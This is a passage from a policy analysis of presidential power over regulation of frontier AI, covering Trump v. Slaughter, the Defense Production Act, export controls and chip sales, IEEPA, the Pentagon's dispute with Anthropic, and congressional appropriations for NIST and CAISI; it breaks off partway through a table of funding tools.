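Much of the president's influence over agency rules comes from the review process under Clinton's 1993 executive order. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs checks draft rules against the president's priorities, weighs their costs and benefits, asks other agencies for comments, and can return a draft for more work. A president can therefore change or delay a rule without issuing a directive.

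Clinton's order exempted independent regulatory commissions from this review. Congress usually gave these commissions several members from both parties, with fixed terms, and let the president fire members only for specific reasons such as neglect of duty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection laws, was one of these commissions.

Trump ended the exemption on February 18, 2025, with Executive Order 14215. It requires the commissions to submit their significant rules for review, but exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy decisions. It also bars executive branch employees from advancing legal interpretations that contradict the president's or the attorney general's. Commissioners could still have resisted if the president could not fire them, so the order's effect depended heavily on his power to remove them.

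### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not claim inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, the only grounds the statute allowed. Slaughter sued and won in the district court.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that Congress's restriction on firing FTC commissioners was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to remove the people who exercise it for him. Because the FTC issues binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, Roberts concluded that its commissioners must answer to the president. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had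 allowed the restriction.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that the history was much less clear than the majority claimed, and that the ruling upset a practice dating from 1887, when Congress created the first modern independent agency.

*Trump v. Slaughter* directly covers only the FTC. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), dozens of other commissions have similar protections, and the president can probably now fire their members at will too. The Federal Reserve is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the protections for its governors, citing the central bank's distinct history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes that ruling as narrow, since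 it rested on the administration's failure to let the governor argue her case. *Slaughter* does not settle whether a president can directly fire lower-ranking officials whom agency heads appoint.

Congress may have given commissions broad powers only because presidents could not control them. The president has gained that control without a new statute. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, pointed out that Congress may now need two-thirds of both chambers to take those powers back, because a president would probably veto any bill that reduced his own authority.

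A Senate majority can respond by refusing to confirm the president's nominees, which leaves seats empty and is not subject to a veto. This works best where a statute sets a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part for a commission to act, but many commissions have no such requirement. Congress could pass a law adding quorums or requiring votes from both parties for major decisions, though the president could veto such a bill.

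The ruling also narrows the choices for anyone designing a federal AI regulator. After *Slaughter*, a president could probably fire every member of a bipartisan commission on his first day, so supporters of an independent commission have less reason to expect it to apply testing rules consistently from one presidency to the next. Congress could still use voting rules to make the regulator harder for a president to control, or write more of the policy into the statute itself.

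### Has the president come to dominate?

*Governing by Decree* (2025), an article in Political Science Quarterly, makes a strong case that the president now dominates policymaking. It argues that political scientists' usual account, in which presidents and Congress make policy together through bargaining, no longer describes government under Trump. According to the article, he has combined heavy use of executive orders with supportive court rulings, weak congressional oversight and threats against opponents.

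Dino Christenson and Douglas Kriner are more skeptical in their book *The Myth of the Imperial Presidency*. They excluded routine and symbolic directives and counted unilateral actions of any kind that The New York Times treated as significant. Presidents averaged about one such action a month, with no clear upward trend across recent administrations.

That is about 12 a year, compared with roughly 90 a year under Rogowski and Kaufman's definition of "significant". The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Presidents may be issuing many more directives of moderate importance while the number of major ones stays roughly flat.

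Christenson and Kriner argue that public opinion constrains presidents more than the formal powers of Congress and the courts do. Christenson told Grossmann that Congress seldom overturns an order, and that a president can often rewrite one that a court has blocked, as Trump did with his first-term travel ban. But hearings, lawsuits and public criticism draw attention to an unpopular order, and presidents who are losing support hold back. In his first two years, Trump issued more significant orders than any president since Carter, but he responded to falling support among independents and the other party's voters much as his predecessors had.

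Andrew Rudalevige raises a different objection in *By Executive Order*, which traces how orders develop inside the executive branch. Thrower's *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* reviews Rudalevige's archival evidence that agencies are central to the process. Many orders begin as proposals from officials rather than the president. Agencies then negotiate over the text, sometimes at length, and some drafts never reach the president. A president who seems to be acting alone may be approving something an agency wanted anyway.

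This is a good reason not to treat every order as evidence of the president's personal power. But it does little to weaken the claim that policymaking has moved away from Congress, because when an agency drafts a policy and the president signs it, the executive branch has still made that policy without a new vote in Congress.

Evidence since January 2025 fits the dominance argument better than earlier evidence. Executive orders surged in 2025, and *Slaughter* then gave Trump greater control over agencies that Congress had designed to be independent of the president. Future presidents will also have that control, even if they are unpopular.

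The pace of orders has fallen, however. By the official numbering, the president issued only 63 from the start of 2026 through September 29, or about 85 a year, still above the average for every president since Truman. Presidents usually issue more orders at the beginning of a term, so the number would probably have fallen anyway, though Christenson and Kriner could point to public opinion as a cause, since voters gave Democrats large majorities in the November elections.

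A count alone cannot separate these explanations. Rogowski told Grossmann that researchers would ideally have a president's private list of desired policies, so they could see which ones he dropped because the public opposed them. Without such a list, they cannot distinguish a president who holds back from one who has already done most of what he wanted.

It is also hard to know whether agencies shaped the 2025 orders as much as Rudalevige found in earlier presidencies. Rogowski's impression of Trump's first term was that many orders came from the top with little review, which may explain why officials had to revise so many of them. Transition teams can also prepare orders before inauguration, and the burst of orders in early 2025 suggests that Trump's team did. But the internal records that could show how much agencies contributed will probably stay closed for years.

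The evidence that presidential power has grown is strongest for control over the executive branch. It is weaker for power over private companies, because a president who can fire every commissioner still needs a statute that lets the commission act. The White House can now direct almost any agency with powers relevant to frontier AI, but most of those powers come from laws Congress wrote before the technology existed.

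## Older statutes that presidents apply to AI, and their limits in court

Presidents have applied four main kinds of older law to AI: defense production, export control, emergency economic powers and procurement. Congress can amend or repeal any of these laws, but a president can veto a bill that removes a power he wants to keep. Congress had an easier way to block executive actions, the legislative veto, which it used for about fifty years until the Supreme Court struck it down in 1983.

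### Why Congress struggles to take a power back

When Congress delegated power, it often added a legislative veto. This clause let one or both chambers cancel an agency's action under the statute by passing a resolution, which did not go to the president.

The Supreme Court ended this practice in *INS v. Chadha*. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed his student visa, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation. The House passed a resolution canceling the suspension. The Court held that the House could not do this alone, because an action that changes someone's legal rights must pass both chambers and go to the president. Justice Byron White warned in dissent that the decision would undo nearly 200 other statutory provisions.

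Most of the delegations survived, so presidents kept the powers while Congress lost its check on them. The National Emergencies Act of 1976, for example, originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's agreement. After *Chadha*, Congress amended the act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House's 248 votes to override fell well short of two-thirds.

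Congress can partly solve this problem by giving a power an expiry date. The president then needs a new vote to keep the power, and a majority in either chamber can refuse. Most of the Defense Production Act works this way, but the main export control and emergency powers statutes have no expiry date.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Its first title lets the president require companies to put some contracts ahead of others when he "deems [it] necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense." Another title provides for loans, purchases and subsidies. The act also lets the government demand information from companies, which the Commerce Department does through industry surveys. In November 2026, the department and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on barriers to industrial 3D printing,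 according to a release carried by Newsroom America.

The survey power has mattered most for AI. President Biden used it in Executive Order 14110 to require reports from developers of the largest models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The government can use a survey to learn what a developer is building and how it tests its models, but not to stop a release.

The Pentagon could also use a priority order to move its requests for computing power or model access ahead of those from commercial customers. In early 2026, officials considered using the act against Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and had refused to let the military use them for every lawful purpose. A priority order probably could not have settled that dispute. Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it does not sell, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular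 terms, unless the department directs otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that it did not sell a version of Claude without its restrictions. The government could have replied that it was ordering the same model and objected only to the terms.

Congress has recently renewed the Defense Production Act for short periods. Most of it lapsed on September 30, 2025, and a law passed that November revived it until January 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). The annual defense act then extended it to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, February 2026 update).

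The Defense Production Act now probably expires on December 11, 2026. The current stopgap spending law runs out that day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A draft of that law from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) includes a section extending the act, next to sections that extend other programs to the same date. The act was still in force on October 22, when Trump used its subsidy powers for oil production and refining, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

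A House bill would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031 and limit the president's use of priority orders to addressing a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but it had no Senate companion by mid-August. The limit may be weaker than it looks, because a president can declare a national emergency on his own.

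### Export controls and the chip sales

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control exports of American goods, software and technology, and their later transfer abroad. The Commerce Department decides which items need a license and which buyers can receive those items. Congress exempted most of this work from notice and comment and from the usual form of court review, so Commerce can change its policy quickly.

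AI depends on advanced chips, and American companies design most of the best ones. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before leaving office, to control where those chips went. The rule gave 18 allies easy access, capped the computing power that most other countries could buy, and kept tight restrictions on China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

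Under the rule, a developer would also need a license to export the weights of a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The rule exempted models whose weights were already public and made exceptions for trusted destinations. It was an unusually direct attempt to license frontier models, but it applied only to exports.

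Most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect on May 15, 2025. On May 13, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Companies could stop preparing that day, without waiting for the months of rulemaking that repeal usually takes.

The administration's policy on chip sales to China then changed several times. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. In April 2025 the government told the company it would need a license to sell the H20 there, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. In July Nvidia said officials had promised to grant the licenses. In August Trump confirmed that the government expected 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from the sales, after first asking for 20 percent. AMD, a rival chipmaker, faced a similar demand.

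This arrangement had a weak legal basis. The 2018 act bars the government from charging a fee for considering a license application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The administration could argue that the companies had agreed to pay voluntarily. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not published a regulation implementing the arrangement. A company waiting for valuable licenses has little reason to sue the office that grants them, and it is unclear who else could sue.

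In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and Trump said the government would take 25 percent. The next month he used a 1962 trade law, rather than the export control statute, to impose a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States, including the H200. Chips made in Taiwan for Chinese buyers would pass through the United States for testing, so the government could collect its share when they arrived. Collecting the money on import may avoid the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

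On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released Commerce's records on the licenses. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11. The total included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as companies tied to China's military.

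By May, however, the companies had not shipped any of these chips, and Nvidia has since said that it stopped sending the H200 to China. The records therefore show only what Commerce was willing to allow. Commerce moved from worldwide limits to approving large sales to China under the same statute, without a new vote in Congress. Members of both parties have since tried to add chip restrictions to the annual defense bill.

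Commerce has also tightened some controls. On November 16 it issued an interim rule on a loophole that let Chinese AI developers rent restricted chips through data centers in other countries. That rule may be more open to challenge than a ban on shipping chips, because a company that rents out a chip keeps it. Earlier in 2026, the House passed a bill to bring remote access explicitly under the 2018 act, so some members evidently doubted that the existing wording clearly covered it.

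### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes mostly from abroad. Presidents use IEEPA for most financial sanctions.

Biden used IEEPA in 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. Under the Treasury Department's rule, which took effect in January 2025, Americans generally cannot invest in a Chinese company that develops an AI model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Congress enacted its own version of these restrictions in December 2025, so the policy no longer depends only on a declared emergency. The Commerce Department also proposed in 2024 requiring cloud companies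 to identify foreign customers and report when those customers train large models, but it did not finish the rule before Biden left office.

The president cannot use IEEPA to regulate personal communications or trade in "informational materials," such as films and publications. Federal judges relied on these exemptions in 2020 to block Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. A developer could argue that model weights or a chatbot's answers are also informational materials. The argument is untested, and the government would probably reply that a model capable of breaking into computer networks is more like a tool than a publication.

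The requirement for a foreign interest is a more basic limit. If an American developer sells a model only to American customers, there may be no foreign property interest for the president to regulate.

### Procurement and the Anthropic dispute

The government can also set conditions on what it buys. In July 2025, Trump told agencies to buy only language models that met his standards for truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Developers could ignore those standards if they did not want federal business.

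Two procurement laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier as a security risk. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of a 2018 law on supply chain security and refers to "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. In 2026 the Pentagon used both against Anthropic, and two courts reached opposite results.

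The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In September 2025, the Pentagon insisted that the model be available for all lawful uses. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic later told the court it had agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

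Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally found on March 3, 2026, that buying from Anthropic posed a supply chain risk under the 2018 law. He also issued a designation under the other statute. The Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels, according to the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, which describes the 2018 law as rarely used.

Challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to bring its case in two courts.

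In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic in August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech, had denied it a fair chance to respond, and had not justified the designation under the statute on adversaries. The officials had considered using the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude, and the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, both of which Lin thought were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

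On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing national security work. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

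The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing its contract terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that the majority had stretched "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended, according to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion column that favors the ruling.

The two decisions are easier to reconcile than their outcomes suggest, because the statutes define risk differently. The disagreement over motive is harder to reconcile, since Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic for its views, while the D.C. Circuit saw a contract dispute.

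Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor. The administration opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

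Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full D.C. Circuit would probably take Anthropic's case. The full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. That is a small sample, though, and the full court rehears very few decisions.

If the September ruling stands, the Pentagon could treat any developer that builds safety restrictions into a model the same way. The ruling allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work, but it does not ban Claude across the federal government or require Anthropic to change the model for anyone else.

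### How courts decide whether an old statute is enough

In *Youngstown* (1952), Justice Jackson placed Truman's seizure of the steel mills in the category where presidential power is weakest, because Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents that power in 1947. Presidents now usually cite a statute, so the dispute is over what the statute means.

For forty years, courts often accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

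Congress can still leave a choice to the executive branch, and courts then check only whether officials stayed within the limits Congress set. The Defense Production Act's phrase "necessary or appropriate" gives the president this kind of discretion. He can use it to decide which contracts matter to national defense, but it gives him much less support for using the act for something other than contracts, supplies or information.

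Under the major questions doctrine, courts apply a stricter test when an agency claims a very large power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court considered an Obama-era plan to reduce carbon emissions by shifting electricity production from coal to gas and renewables. The Environmental Protection Agency relied on a little-used section of the Clean Air Act that let it base limits on the "best system of emission reduction." The Court held, 6–3, that the agency needed "clear congressional authorization" for a decision of such economic and political importance. The Court was also suspicious because Congress had repeatedly considered similar programs without passing them.

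Critics object that the doctrine lets judges disregard broad wording that Congress chose deliberately. Supporters reply that Congress rarely hides a major national policy in a minor section of an old law.

The Supreme Court applied these ideas to a president's emergency powers in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. In 2025, Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from most countries. The act lets the president "regulate … importation" but does not mention tariffs. On February 20, 2026, the Court held 6–3 that those words do not authorize tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, 2026).

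Only three of the six justices, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. Roberts wrote that neither an emergency nor a connection to foreign affairs prevents courts from applying the doctrine, according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026). Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case.

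A president therefore cannot assume that an emergency will persuade a court to read an old law broadly. But the Court has not settled whether the major questions doctrine applies fully to foreign affairs, because that part of Roberts's opinion did not have a majority.

### A license for frontier models

Suppose the Commerce Department required developers to get a license before releasing any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations to American customers. To get one, a developer would have to pass government tests of whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. The administration could try to base the rule on any of the four authorities.

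| Authority | Best argument for the rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Advanced AI is essential to national defense, and the president may allocate scarce materials and services | The rule keeps a product off the market instead of directing supplies toward defense |
| Export Control Reform Act | A model released online can reach foreign users | A release limited to American customers is mostly not an export |
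| IEEPA | Foreign governments or criminals could misuse the model | A domestic sale may involve no foreign property interest, and the information exemption may apply |
| Procurement law | Agencies can require tests for the models they buy | It covers only companies that want federal business |

A court would probably find that the statute does not cover the rule, because none of the four authorities clearly lets the government license the sale of a commercial product within the United States. The rule would survive *Youngstown*'s first question, since Commerce would have a statute to cite, but after *Loper Bright* the judges would not defer to Commerce's reading of that statute.

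The Defense Production Act is attractive because its power over scarce materials extends to the civilian market, but using that power requires a finding of scarcity. That finding fits chips or electricity much better than a finished model, which a developer can easily copy. The rule also addresses the danger of too many people having the model, which is the opposite of scarcity.

If a judge thought the wording was unclear, the major questions doctrine would be the next obstacle. A licensing rule would affect one of the country's most valuable industries under a law written for another purpose, and Congress has considered AI bills for years without creating a general licensing system. Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh voted to uphold Trump's tariffs, but they had also joined the majority in *West Virginia*, so their tariff votes are weak evidence that they would accept a domestic licensing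 rule.

A narrower policy would have a better chance in court. The Commerce Department could require a license to export a closed model's weights, as the Diffusion Rule did, or use an industry survey to ask for test results. Neither measure would stop an American developer from releasing a dangerous model at home.

### The argument for deference on national security

The best argument for the licensing rule is that courts often defer to the president on national security. In April 2026, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military decisions during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A court could reason the same way if government tests found that a model could help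 make a biological weapon. Judges cannot easily repeat those tests, and the evidence may be secret.

Supporters could also argue that Congress wrote these laws broadly on purpose because it could not predict future threats. Judge Richard Taranto made this argument for the four dissenters among eleven judges when a lower court heard the tariff case. He called IEEPA an "eyes-open congressional grant of broad emergency authority," as quoted in The Daily Signal's *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court's Tariff Ruling*. Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Supreme Court had never applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy.

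The choice of statute could also help the government, because the export control act excludes the usual form of court review. A developer would have to show that the rule was unconstitutional or plainly outside Commerce's power. The second claim is hard to win, and in 2025 the Supreme Court compared it to a Hail Mary pass.

These arguments are stronger on whether a threat exists than on what a statute allows. A judge may accept the president's word that a model is dangerous and still find that Congress never gave him power to license it. The Anthropic case is also a limited precedent, because the Pentagon was deciding what to use in its own systems and the majority thought the statute's wording covered the company's conduct. A licensing rule would control sales between private companies and civilians, which is closer to *Youngstown*, where the Court struck down Truman's order despite a war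 and a threatened steel shortage.

Deference could matter more while a lawsuit is pending. Importers paid the IEEPA tariffs for about a year before the Supreme Court ruled against them. On the day Trump lost, he announced new tariffs under another trade law, which allows them for 150 days unless Congress extends them. A licensing rule that lasted a year could affect several generations of frontier models, even if a court eventually struck it down. The rule could last longer if developers decided that complying was cheaper than fighting an administration that also buys their models and controls their chip exports.

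## How Congress steers policy through the budget

A president can protect an executive order that most of Congress dislikes by vetoing any law that would undo it, but needs Congress to pass new laws to keep agencies funded. The Constitution bars agencies from spending without an appropriation, and most of their operating money lasts one fiscal year, from October 1 to September 30, so it runs out if Congress does nothing.

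In recent years, only about a quarter of federal spending, roughly $1.8 trillion of about $7 trillion, has depended on these annual votes. The Senate Appropriations Committee's figure of one-third is too high for recent budgets. Permanent laws cover most of the rest, including Social Security, Medicare and interest on the debt. But the annual bills fund nearly every office that deals with frontier AI, including CAISI and the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls.

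When Congress misses the deadline, agencies without other money have to close. They furlough some employees, keep others for essential work, and pause grants, permits and routine contracts, as Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* (2026) explains. Work can continue where Congress has provided money for longer than a year. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is partly protected because Congress lets it keep its research money until the money is spent.

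The deadline also weakens the veto. A president can veto a separate bill that restricts an agency without losing any funding, but vetoing a spending bill over one clause also rejects the money for every agency in it. But a spending bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and members fear being blamed for a shutdown, so most of the clauses that survive are ones negotiators from both parties can accept.

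### From request to law

The annual budget process begins with the president's request, which is only a proposal. For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress to cut NIST's funding by $325 million from its 2025 level, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk.

The House and Senate Appropriations Committees each have 12 subcommittees, which write one bill each. NIST falls under the bill for Commerce, Justice and science agencies. The House subcommittee proposed $1.28 billion for NIST, nearly $123 million more than in 2025. *Senate appropriators advance fiscal 2026 spending bill* (Friedman, 2025) reports that the full Senate committee approved $1.6 billion in July 2025 by 19 votes to 10. Each committee also publishes a report that explains the numbers and gives agencies more detailed directions.

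Each chamber is then supposed to pass its bills and send members to a conference committee to settle the differences. In practice, senior appropriators often negotiate the final text instead. Congress had not finished by October 1, 2025, and the government shut down for 43 days. In November, it passed three of the 12 bills and a continuing resolution, which temporarily funded the remaining agencies at about the previous year's level.

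Negotiators released a package containing the Commerce bill on January 5, 2026. The Senate passed it 82–15, and Trump signed it on January 23, nearly four months into the fiscal year, according to *Final FY2026 NASA/NOAA Appropriations Bill Clears Senate, White House is Next* (2026). NIST received $1.847 billion.

Congress rejected most of the cuts that Trump wanted in these bills. He had asked for a 57 percent cut to the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, but the package cut its budget by almost 4 percent, as MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal* reported. Republicans held both chambers at the time, so this is good evidence that Congress still decides how much to appropriate. It is weaker evidence about what agencies spend, because a president may try to impound the money.

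Fiscal 2027 appropriations are further behind. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) approved its Commerce bill 32–28 in May, but the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not post a draft until November 12. By November 24 the House had passed three of the 12 bills and the Senate none, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026).

Agencies are running on a continuing resolution that expires on December 11, 2026. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has sent Congress a list of exceptions it wants in another one, lasting through March 31, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), published on December 3. A second resolution would leave the final decisions to the new Democratic majorities, which is why Senator Patty Murray, who is set to lead the Senate committee, prefers to wait. The two parties were still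 far apart on November 20, when Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) described a December shutdown as a growing possibility.

### Riders, floors and report language

A rider is a provision in a spending bill that forbids or requires a particular use of the money. House and Senate rules generally bar members from writing new policy into these bills, but allow them to limit how the money is used. Members therefore often use limitation riders, which are worded as "none of the funds may be used to" do something.

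Through December 11, the current continuing resolution bars OMB from finalizing or applying its proposed changes to the rules for federal financial assistance, according to The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). OMB can return to the proposal after that date unless Congress renews the restriction.

Congress can set a floor or a ceiling on what an agency spends for a particular purpose. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026), its Commerce bill for fiscal 2027, requires the department's trade agency to spend at least $16.4 million on enforcing duties against unfairly priced or subsidized Chinese goods. The same bill lets the export-control bureau spend no more than $13,500 on official entertaining abroad.

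A reporting condition requires an agency to provide information. For example, H.R. 8845 requires the commerce secretary to give Congress an estimate of what every NIST construction project above $5 million will cost in each of the next five years. Congress can strengthen such a condition by withholding part of an agency's money until the report arrives.

Directions in committee reports and in the joint statement that explains a final bill are normally not law. Agencies usually follow them anyway, because the same committees will write their next budget. Congress can make these directions binding by referring to them in the bill. For example, the Senate's draft foreign aid bill for fiscal 2027 requires spending of at least the amounts in the explanatory statement's tables, according to KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026).

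### How much riders change

Jason MacDonald, a political scientist at West Virginia University, thinks scholars underrate limitation riders. In *Limitation Riders and Congressional Influence over Bureaucratic Policy Decisions* (2010), he developed a theory of why riders give a majority of legislators better policies than they would otherwise get, and tested it by analyzing the volume of limitation riders in bills.

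Riders weaken one of the main conclusions of Moe and Howell's model. In the hypothetical example about AI testing, the president moved policy from 50 to 65 and could veto any bill that moved it back. Suppose Congress adds a rider to the Commerce Department's annual spending bill that forbids the department from spending money to carry out his order. He can block the rider only by vetoing the whole bill, so he must decide whether the extra 15 points are worth closing the department.

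MacDonald's later paper, *Congressional Power over Executive Branch Policy Making*, examused riders from 1989 to 2009 that forbade agencies from issuing regulations. He found evidence that riders let Congress influence agencies under divided government, when it would otherwise have little control over them. Divided government returns in January 2027, so Democrats will probably rely on riders more than on separate bills that Trump can veto.

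But the number of riders is a poor measure of their effect. An agency may never have planned to do what a rider forbids, and Congress often repeats old riders, which raises the total without changing policy. The number can also understate Congress's influence, because an agency that expects a rider may drop its plan before anyone writes one. Both problems are hard to solve because researchers would need to know what the agency would have done without the rider or the threat of one.

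Limitation riders are also much better at stopping an agency than at making it act. They suit members who think an agency regulates too much, but they are less useful to members who want the government to test frontier models more thoroughly, because barring the Commerce Department from spending money does not make it run tests.

The law professor Neal Devins raised a different objection in 1987. He argued that members cannot fully consider or explain a policy while writing a spending bill, and that riders can make the other branches less effective. He accepted, however, that Congress sometimes needs riders. A rider on AI testing might be one sentence in a bill hundreds of pages long, written by members who specialize in budgets rather than technology.

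### The money for NIST and CAISI

NIST's research account funds CAISI. The table below shows NIST's whole budget in millions of dollars and lists earmarks (projects that members of Congress direct to particular institutions) separately. Most figures come from the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The 2026 request is calculated from the cut MeriTalk reported, and the last row comes from H.R. 8845.

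| Fiscal year and stage | Total | Earmarks | Total without earmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, enacted | 1,156.9 | 0 | 1,156.9 |
| 2026, request | about 832 | 0 | about 832 |
| 2026, enacted | 1,847.1 | 663.2 | 1,183.9 |
| 2027, request | 853.9 | 0 | 853.9 |
| 2027, House committee bill | 1,299.8 | 274.6 | 1,025.2 |

NIST's budget grew by about 2 percent in 2026 excluding earmarks, which account for nearly all of its apparent 60 percent increase. Only nonprofit entities can currently receive earmarks, according to Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service.

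The House bill for 2027 also provides less for NIST's own research than the bill's total suggests. It keeps a $175 million small-manufacturer program that the administration wants to end. But after earmarks, it leaves $725.4 million in the research account, slightly less than the $729.2 million the administration requested.

CAISI's own budget is much smaller. For fiscal 2025, Congress funded agencies through a year-long continuing resolution, which set no separate amount for CAISI. The explanatory statement for fiscal 2026 provided at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, including up to $10 million for CAISI, and directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI. The $10 million is a ceiling, so NIST could spend much less on CAISI without contradicting the statement.

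For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $27 million for CAISI while proposing to cut NIST as a whole by more than half. About $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign AI systems, and $5 million for researching frontier models and publishing the results. The request also included 34 new positions for AI work at NIST. If Congress wants more testing, it can start by funding the president's request for CAISI.

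The delay in passing the spending bills makes that harder. A continuing resolution generally keeps programs at the previous year's rate and blocks new activities. Unless Congress makes an exception, CAISI will have to wait for its increase, at least until halfway through the fiscal year if the next resolution lasts through March. A House bill covered by Roll Call (2026) would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI but would not provide the money.

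Both chambers want to spend much more on the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips. Its budget for fiscal 2026 is $235 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. The House bill for 2027 would provide $450 million, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft would provide $414.2 million, so a large increase is likely if Congress passes a full-year bill. The bureau could use the money to hire more investigators and license reviewers, but it could still approve chip sales to China if the president wanted them.

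### What Congress could require of CAISI

If members of Congress wanted CAISI to test every major frontier model before its release, they could use NIST's part of the Commerce bill in several ways.

| Tool | Possible clause | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Funding floor | NIST must spend at least $27 million on CAISI | Protects the office from NIST managers who would rather spend the money elsewhere |
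| Limitation rider | NIST may not use funds to close CAISI or withdraw from its testing agreements | Keeps the government in the agreements for the year, but developers can still leave |
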